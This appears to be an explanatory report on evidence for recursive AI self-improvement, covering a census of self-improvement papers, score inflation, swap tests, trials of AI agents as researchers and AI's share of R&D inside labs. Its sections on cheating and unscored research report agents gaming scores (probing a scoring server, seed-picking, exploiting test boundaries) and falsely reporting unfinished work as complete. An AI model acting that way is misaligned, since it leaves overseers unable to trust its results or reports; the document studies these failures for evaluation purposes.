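Several learners beat one by an average of about 10 points over the five rounds with either model. That is good evidence that dividing up the learning helps, although the two versions may not have used the same amount of compute. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and later scores went up and down without a trend. Choosing the round with the best training score would have given DeepSeek 48% on the test tasks, not 55%.

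The learners also record what went wrong in their own learning, so in principle Recursa can change its improver. But Zhu and colleagues do not report a swap test, and the later rounds were flat, with no sign that learning became more effective. They leave improving the model and the harness to future work, and suggest using the collected notes as training data. Recursa would then resemble MASS, except that people could read the lessons before the model learned them. They would need to read carefully, because a false lesson is much harder to remove from a trained model than from a file.

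## How well published self-improvement claims are tested

MASS and Recursa are among many recent papers on recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng published a census of the evidence in such papers. Most researchers test whether the final system is better. Far fewer run the loop again to see whether the gains repeat, and very few run a swap test to see whether the improver got better.

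### How the census worked

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint site arXiv for titles and abstracts that contained "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) or a close variant. They found 173 papers posted up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them since 1 September. They removed surveys, pure theory, benchmarks and papers whose authors never ran a self-improvement loop, but kept studies whose loops failed. This left 114 studies. In 90 of them, the researchers call their own system RSI, and in the other 24 they mention RSI only as a motivation.

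An AI assistant read every paper and filled in 30 items about each. A human then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader, who did not know whose answers were whose, sided with the human 174 times. The census uses the corrected answers for that sample. Another independent coder assessed the improver comparisons in all the relevant studies. No human checked the remaining answers one by one, but the sample is a useful guide to their reliability.

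| Evidence reported | 90 RSI studies | Human-checked sample of 29 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Product tested at least partly beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% |
| Product tested on tasks never used for selection | 60% | 41% |
| Outside tests at several rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Two or more reruns of the loop, each with an outside test | 22% | 14% |
| Comparison with another method on a matched budget | 37% | 34% |

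The sample has 29 studies because one proved ineligible, and seven of the 29 mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation. Even so, the 60% figure is probably too high, because the assistant seems to have been too lenient in judging whether researchers kept their test tasks separate.

Twenty-seven studies account for the drop from 90% to 60%. In 14, the researchers also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. In five, they kept only some of the tasks separate, and in eight, they did not explain the separation.

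Reruns are rare, partly because they are expensive. Of the RSI studies, 73% report a single run or do not give the number of runs.

### How selection inflates a score

The first of three mathematical results in the census concerns loops that keep worthless changes because of lucky scores. The more changes a loop tries, the larger the false gain. Suppose chance typically moves a score by 5 points, as it does for an agent that solves about half of 100 test tasks. If chance affects each score independently, a loop that tries 25 useless changes will, on average, report a gain of about 10 points, and one that tries 1,000 will report about 16.

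Real loops usually inflate their scores less than this, because they test every version on the same tasks, so luck affects the versions' scores in much the same way. But when researchers retested 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that limits how often a self-improvement loop accepts a useless or harmful change. REUSE compares each new version with the current one on a fixed set of tasks and counts only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If the new version is no better, it should succeed on at most about half of these. REUSE accepts it only if it succeeds on so many that luck is a very unlikely explanation.

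A loop can also adapt to a test by learning from its earlier scores. REUSE therefore hides the scores from the improver and reveals only which change, if any, it accepted. The improver can then learn about the test tasks only from the sequence of decisions. REUSE divides a total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could arise under every possible sequence. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K new candidates per round, each comparison gets

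δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. With α at 5%, the chance that the loop accepts even one useless or harmful change during the whole run is at most 5%.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on loops in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, revised a program for classifying data. Each loop ran for 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round. They counted an accepted change as false if it brought no real gain, which they checked on a separate set of 50,000 examples. The table gives some of the results with 2,000 test examples.

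| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain, in points | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 |
| Ordinary significance test | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Significance test with the error allowance split equally | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The share of false acceptances fell from as much as 20.7%, with population search, to zero. REUSE also made none with 10,000 test examples. However, false acceptances did little lasting harm here. The loop that kept the highest score ended with just as good a program, and its test score overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. REUSE is more useful when people need to trust each step, for example because one bad change could be dangerous or hard to undo.

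The guarantee also requires larger improvements later in a long run. Suppose two versions of a system get different results on 20% of 2,000 tasks, and the loop tries eight candidates per round. The new version needs a lead of about 3 percentage points to pass in the first round, but about 8 points in round 100 if the loop has already accepted three changes. With 200 tasks, the most that the Darwin Gödel Machine used per agent during its run, the new version would need a lead of about 10 points even in the first round. Most useful changes to an agent are probably smaller than that, so REUSE would reject them unless researchers had much larger test sets. Sun and colleagues have not yet tried REUSE on coding agents or model training.

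### Loops that improved only by their own measure

Testing on new tasks is not enough if the outside grader makes the same mistakes as the loop's own judge. Suppose the judge overrates long answers, and the loop learns to write answers that are longer but no better, raising its score by 10 points. An outside grader with half as strong a preference for length would report a gain of 5 points. In general, according to the second mathematical result in the census, the false gain equals the growth in the judge's bias multiplied by the fraction of that bias that the outside grader shares.

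Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so using a different company's model as the judge would not have solved the problem.

The census includes several loops whose own scores were similarly misleading:

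- A robot-learning loop ran for 123 rounds and accepted new skills that had passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task. One test counted a reach as successful if the arm got within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at the boundary.
- In an experiment on RRSI, a method for improving harnesses, a version without the method's protections against overfitting had the highest score on the development tasks, at 92.8. On different kinds of task it averaged 40.3, within a point of the original harness.
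- ECG-RSI, which works on heart recordings, cut its error rate on its feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 and then 0.4, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round.

A self-improvement loop can succeed even if it gains less on outside benchmarks than on its own tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score on its own coding tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of about 42 points. The resulting harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two outside benchmarks, which is a much smaller improvement but still a substantial one.

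In 64 of the 90 RSI studies, the researchers did not report the two kinds of score in a way that would reveal a gap. Of the other 26 studies, 22 had at least some gap, which is a good reason to distrust a loop's own score when no outside score accompanies it. That 85% rate may overstate how often loops mislead their developers, because researchers may be more likely to report both scores when they differ, and in some cases the gap affected only a baseline or a rejected version.

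### The four matched swap tests

In 26 of the RSI studies, the researchers claim to have produced a better improver. They report a related comparison in 23 of these, and their own method did better in 22. Only four of the 23 comparisons were swap tests with identical starting systems and matched budgets. Three more used identical starting systems, but the researchers did not state that the budgets matched. Seven compared a loop that could change its improver with one that could not, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator. The third mathematical result in the census implies that more runs of the same loops could not replace the missing swap tests, because the improver and the system it works on change together.

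*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports the oldest of the four swap tests. Its improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and keeps the highest-scoring one. Since the improver is itself code, it can also work on itself. The researchers gave the improver from each round the same starting program for a pattern-finding problem with noisy data. With GPT-4, the later improvers produced better programs on average over one to three rounds, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, they produced worse ones. An improver that GPT-4 had developed over four rounds also beat the original on five new tasks, by 1.5 to 54 points.

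*Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws overview figures for scientific papers. The system uses written drawing instructions, which an "updater" revises in response to human feedback. The original updater and a learned version each revised the same instructions using the same feedback. On 48 test papers, the figures showed 81.6% of the required relationships correctly with the original updater and 91.5% with the learned one. The difference is clear, but it comes from one learning history and one set of starting instructions. The learned updater may also have had an advantage, because it had probably already been revised in light of the same feedback. People chose which updates to keep, so the system did not improve by itself.

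The other two matched tests are in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) and the MASS experiment by Lee and colleagues. MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original by 2.3 points on coding and science problems with checkable answers. In MASS, the trained model designed better workflows than the original, though mostly for tasks related to its training.

Tests of four quite different systems provide evidence that improvers can get better, but much weaker evidence of a self-sustaining process. Three of the tests compare only two improvers, and STOP ran too few rounds to show whether the gains were growing. The selection also favours positive results, because researchers whose swap test shows no advantage are less likely to claim a better improver. For example, AIDE² is not among the 26 because Weco AI ran a swap test and called the result inconclusive.

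### What the census leaves out

The search covered only arXiv papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but many researchers work on similar loops under other names. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same questions to 20 well-known works, 18 of them from outside their search. Only nine tested the product on tasks never used for selection, and five tested two or more reruns. Eight make claims about a better improver, and of those only STOP had a matched swap test. These gaps in testing therefore aren't limited to papers that use the phrase, though 20 selected works cannot show how common they are across the field.

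The strict rules can also exclude useful evidence. The census does not count the main hyperagent transfer experiment as a swap test, because it moved the task agent along with the improver. But Zhang and colleagues also transferred the improver alone, and it did about as well as the two together.

A claim can be true without adequate published evidence. A loop that its developers ran once may work every time, and an improver may have become better without anyone testing it. The census therefore shows only how many claims have adequate support.

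*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the census took some of its distinctions, and its 20 well-known works, from that survey.

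Chen, Wang and Qu add that demonstrated gains are strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, as with proof checkers, and weakest where a model judges itself. They also point out that outsiders can see only what AI companies choose to publish. This is a serious gap because the companies have the strongest models and by far the most computing power. One of them could have run a convincing or a failed swap test without anyone outside knowing.

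## Two trials of AI agents as independent AI researchers

In 2026, two groups of researchers gave AI agents an AI research question and let them work on it for days with little human help. A team of agents at Anthropic almost completely solved its problem. In the other experiment, co-led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, agents wrote two papers that experts rejected. The results probably differed mainly because Anthropic's agents could check each idea against a score, while the others had to judge for themselves whether they were making progress.

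### Nine agents and one number

The problem in Anthropic's trial was weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. People may face a similar problem when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small Qwen models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other. The models had to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The larger model was trained on the smaller one's guesses instead of correct answers.

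The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ideal student − teacher).

Each term is a model's performance on test data, and the ideal student is the strong model trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as the ideal student.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With these scores, if the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ideal student 80%, the researchers' student would be right about 65% of the time and the agents' student about 79%.

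The agents had some advantages in this comparison. Even at ten hours a day, the two researchers would have put in 140 hours between them, less than a fifth of the agents' total. The researchers also kept to existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result is good evidence that $18,000 can buy a lot of progress on this kind of problem, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas per hour.

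Each agent chose its own ideas and experiments, posted its findings on a shared forum, and uploaded its code for the others to build on. Agents could get the PGR for any set of predictions from a server, as often as they asked. One method, which scored 0.75, checked how well the teacher's labels fitted the strong model's own grouping of similar examples. It then trained the strong model only on the half of the examples whose labels fitted best.

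People made an important contribution by giving each agent a different, vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored lower, at almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed guidance made the results worse, as agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did less well than agents that could run a small test before committing to a full experiment.

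### Cheating and transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run that scored highest by chance. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

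Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test data also guided their search, and the 0.97 may be somewhat inflated. Tests on new tasks are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the researchers could adjust its settings but not its design. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on coding.

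Wen and colleagues also took a method that had previously scored 0.78 and tested it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. This suggests that the agents' methods partly relied on features of the small models and their data. It doesn't rule out transfer to large models, because the researchers tried only one method and suspect that their simple setup caused the failure.

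A follow-up provides stronger evidence that the agents' methods transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, the agents optimised for several benchmarks, and the researchers withheld another for testing. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. Selected methods still produced gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

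The same study collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents' advantage may therefore be due more to feedback than to having better ideas.

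One test came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to correct all ten behaviours at once. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. So one model can substantially improve a somewhat stronger one, at least on the audit it is optimising for. However, the training improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its research ability, so it did not make the next round of improvement any easier.

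### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested less clearly defined work. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

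The trials used research questions from two papers. The first question was whether a language model's "personas" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data whose correct answers are not yet known. For each question, an Opus 4.8 agent had $3,000 of API credit, GPU time and six days, including a one-day extension. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and could start helper agents.

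As reviewers, the authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the TabPFN paper 1, a "Strong Reject". Engineering was not the reason, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU servers that kept crashing. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents first ran into trouble when deciding which hypotheses to keep. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped after five because the first had produced some positive results. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with mostly artificial changes to the data. It spent the roughly 110 hours left before the original deadline checking and revising a paper that argued against the kind of detector it had failed to build. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed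 the paper, called this reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

A helper agent that saw only the paper reviewed each draft and did not recommend acceptance in any of the fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, such as hand-picked traits and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not discard the approach and start again, although they had the time and money.

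Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, which was an advantage over Anthropic's agents. Their agents also dropped attractive claims when experiments failed to support them. These agents had no score to manipulate, but two runs can't show that agents are more honest without one.

### Why the results differ

| | Anthropic's experiment | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, on Opus 4.6 | One main agent per question, on Opus 4.8, with helpers |
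| Goal | Raise the PGR | Write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference |
| Feedback | An exact score, without limit | AI reviews of drafts |
| Cost | About $18,000 in total | Less than half of $3,000 in API credit per paper, plus GPU time |
| Comparison | Two researchers tuning existing methods for a week | The standards of researchers who had spent months on the question |
| Result | 0.97 against 0.23 | 2/6 and 1/6 |

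The score seems to be a more important explanation than the model or the budget. An agent with a PGR of 0.3 can see that its method is poor and that much better results may be possible. The TabPFN agent could only guess whether six failed approaches meant that the task was impossible or that it should try a seventh. A weaker model is not the explanation, since Anthropic's agents ran on the older one, and lack of money is unlikely to be, because the shadow agents did not spend their whole budget.

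Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas may compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This depends on recognising the good ones. A reliable score can pick them out, much as a proof checker can find a rare valid proof among thousands of attempts, but a fallible judge is much less effective. Suppose that 1 idea in 50 is good, and that the judge accepts 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. Out of every 100 ideas, it accepts 1.8 good ones and 9.8 bad ones on average, so only about 16% of the ideas it accepts are good, however many ideas are generated.

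How the agents were organised may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic's agents also settled on similar ideas too early when they had no assigned starting points. Kirgis and colleagues did not try a team of nine agents that each had a different direction, but they did repeat the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that uses several agents. It found a real dataset of the kind the first agent had mostly replaced with artificial ones. However, it spent nearly all its API credit in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper again made no new contribution.

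Two rejections are also very little data. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The agents' logs are more persuasive than the two grades because they show the same errors of judgment in every run.

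No human researchers attempted the questions in six days, so it is also unclear how well people would have done. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes a test that would help make this comparison. Researchers would give an agent the notes, code and other records of a completed project, have it continue the work, and compare its performance with a human baseline.

### Newer models on unscored research

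Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. For now, the closest evidence comes from two October studies by other groups, which find clear progress but similar weaknesses.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research projects. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the projects as unpublished extensions of their own papers and specified what a successful follow-up would have to establish. About half of the projects had no single number to improve. Each agent attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition set for its project.

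That result overstates how badly the papers did, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 papers lacked some required file or record. The partial scores are more useful. Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, met 60% of the conditions specific to each project, while GPT-6 Astra met 84%. The honesty checks covered false claims of completed work and numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6 Astra passed all of these checks on 11 of its 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 did so on none. However, GPT-6 Astra was the judge, so it graded its own papers.

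Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used that schedule to check whether everything was finished and got a result of 41 out of 41. In 34 attempts, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or accepted a worse solution. This closely resembles what happened in the shadow evaluations, although here the agents knew exactly what the scientists wanted. Agents are commonly overconfident that their work is finished in other settings too. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of the harness Claude Code in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

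The other study, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), separates coming up with ideas from choosing among them. It gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, usually five per paper. The models ranked their proposals and predicted the outcomes. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

AI judges considered 194 of the proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it beat taking the experiment the agent wrote down first. So current models seem to produce worthwhile hypotheses fairly often, but their ability to pick the best one remains doubtful. Teams with two proposers, a critic and a leader cost about $24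 per set of proposals, compared with $15 for a single agent, and were not measurably better on average.

### What a self-improvement loop would need

A system that improves AI would need to do work that has a score, such as making training code faster or tuning a known method. It would also need to decide which ability to aim for, design a test for it and recognise when a whole approach has failed, and these tasks usually have no score.

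Anthropic's experiment suggests that agents can already do much of the scored work cheaply. But people chose the problem, built the tests, removed shortcuts from the data and disqualified results obtained by cheating. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation". The shadow evaluations suggest that mid-2026 models running a self-improvement loop would have struggled to do these jobs themselves. They might also have built the next model on a result that a careful researcher would have rejected.

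Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that unscored work could therefore limit the whole process. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If half of a research project is scored work and agents make that half 100 times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

times as fast. They expect agents to make rapid progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not to bring about explosive progress in this way.

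However, the unscored share may shrink. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* turned open questions into lists of conditions that a model could check, and developers could train agents on such lists. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train judges for tasks without a clear score.

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations are a hopeful sign for this approach, because they spotted serious faults that the agents failed to fix. But they saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Researchers would first need to test the reviewers on both good and bad papers. They would then need to check that agents trained to get high ratings from the reviewers did better research, since Anthropic's agents found ways to exploit even a simple numerical score.

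## AI research inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outside trials like these, AI companies use agents every day to develop their next models. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all disclosed something about the extent of this use. Their figures measure activity, output or effect. Activity is the work put into research, such as the code agents write and the hours they run. Output is what that work produces, such as completed tasks, experiments and findings. Effect is how much faster the models improve as a result. Activity can rise tenfold while output rises much less, and the effect may be smaller still if the company has too few chips to test its ideas.

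With AlphaEvolve, a coding agent announced in May 2025, Google DeepMind reported an early case of its Gemini models helping to train their successors. The models proposed changes to programs, and automatic tests selected the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one important computation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, because the computation was a small part of the whole.

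### Code and agent hours

The most widely quoted figures are for the share of code written by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In its October filing to go public, Anthropic put the September share at over 90%. At Google DeepMind, AI writes more than 75% of the code, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish article on the safety report for the model Gemini 4 Argon.

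These shares include all the code AI wrote, whether or not a person decided what it should do. Tamindir also reports that in September 11.9% of Google DeepMind's code changes involved very little human effort. The two Google figures may have been calculated differently, but the gap between them suggests that people were still closely involved in most of what AI wrote. The share of AI-written code will also soon stop being informative, since it can't rise much above 90%.

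Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that people would have left undone. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of work.

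OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and notes that it includes helper agents started by other agents. That is about one agent per person running day and night.

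An agent may do a week's work in an hour or spend the hour on something useless, so research is not necessarily 3.1 times as productive. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used over $600 of agent time a day at public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

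### Tasks and experiments

OpenAI ran more experiments per experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that it also had much more computing power by then, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

Agents seem to have removed a source of delay in OpenAI's research. Several teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main technical-support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The company does not say how much time the agents saved.

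OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Naam infers from OpenAI's charts that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. Agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Naam estimates that their unaided success rate is 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On coding benchmarks, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at 80% of tasks that take people three hours.

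The gap is probably smaller than that. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, and nobody is there to interrupt. A researcher at work may step in because the request was unclear or because the goal has changed, even when the agent would have succeeded alone. Long tasks are also not just chains of short ones. If each 15-minute stretch had an independent 86% chance of needing no help, an agent would get through a four-hour task unaided only

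0.86¹⁶ ≈ 9%

of the time. If "over half" means something close to half, OpenAI's agents finished many more long tasks than that without help. The 15-minute figure is still useful as a rough guide to how long researchers could rely on agents without stepping in during the first seven months of 2026.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate, but the two companies' tasks and judges differ too much to compare the rates. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

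According to its own measurements, OpenAI has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### The cost of an improvement

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But agents will find far fewer easy improvements in the code at a leading AI company, because experts have already spent years improving it.

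The "expenditure horizon" is a way to measure what agents can add to such code. Suppose agents achieve an improvement A(x) when someone spends x dollars on them, and people achieve H(x) for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget x* at which

A(x*) = H(x*).

People become better value than agents above that budget. The budget covers wages, the cost of running the agents, and the computing cost of experiments.

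In 2026 researchers estimated this horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By March, contestants had cut the time to 85.56 seconds. Two regular contributors said in interviews that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, which would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour. The researchers then spent more than $10,000 having agents try to beat the record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when the researchers retested their code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make gains, and the highest horizons were around $3,000.

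At roughly $2,500 per 1%, people would get an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second of training time, for $3,000. Agents were therefore cheaper for only about the first 1% of improvement on code that people had already improved many times. The agents' harness was wasteful, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and newer models would probably do better. The estimate also compares agents alone with people alone, whereas the companies use the two together. But it helps explain how a model can make simple training code 52 times as fast without speeding up a company's progress nearly as much.

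### How Anthropic rates who leads the work

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's entire AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

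The important boundary is between AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. For example, it would be AL3 if a researcher told Claude which five settings to try on a slow training run, and AL4 if the researcher asked Claude to find out why the run was slow and got back a tested fix.

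Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records, such as Slack messages. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which requires a system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

The main weakness of this method is that Claude models rate Claude's contribution. AI raters can be unreliable even when they have no stake in the answer, as the corrections to the AI assistant's coding in the October census showed. An AI rater might also miss human direction that was never written down, such as a solution a researcher suggested in conversation.

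The February figure is some reassurance, since it could not have been below 1% if the same rater had been mislabelling, say, 15% of ordinary work as AI-led. But the rater may make more errors now, because much more of the work is near the boundary between AL3 and AL4 and agents may write more of the records themselves. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

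The share of work led by Claude almost certainly rose a lot, even if the true figure is somewhat different from 26%. But this share doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people supplied nearly all the ideas that made the next model better, or a few of Claude's projects could matter more than everything else.

### Whether models are improving faster

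Companies have found it much harder to measure the effect on progress. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high. METR (2026) considered the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

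Even an accurate figure for productivity would leave open how much faster the models improve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's view that AI would have to raise productivity about ten times as much as it does now before overall progress doubled. Redwood takes this to mean that people would have to work about 40 times as fast, and thinks that 5 times would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress grows as some power of the speed of labour. A fourfold gain would then make progress

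- 4^(ln 2 / ln 40) ≈ 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's view, and
- 4^(ln 2 / ln 5) ≈ 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

The disagreement is mainly about how much a shortage of computing power would limit researchers who work faster. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

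In November METR published an investigation of Anthropic, for which it had unusually deep access to the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

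METR's central estimate suggests that AI has sped up progress moderately so far. If progress doubled and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, progress without AI would have been less than 1.5 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have made progress at least a third faster, and up to twice as fast if it accounted for the whole increase. At the low end of METR's range, the speedup could be as small as 13%.

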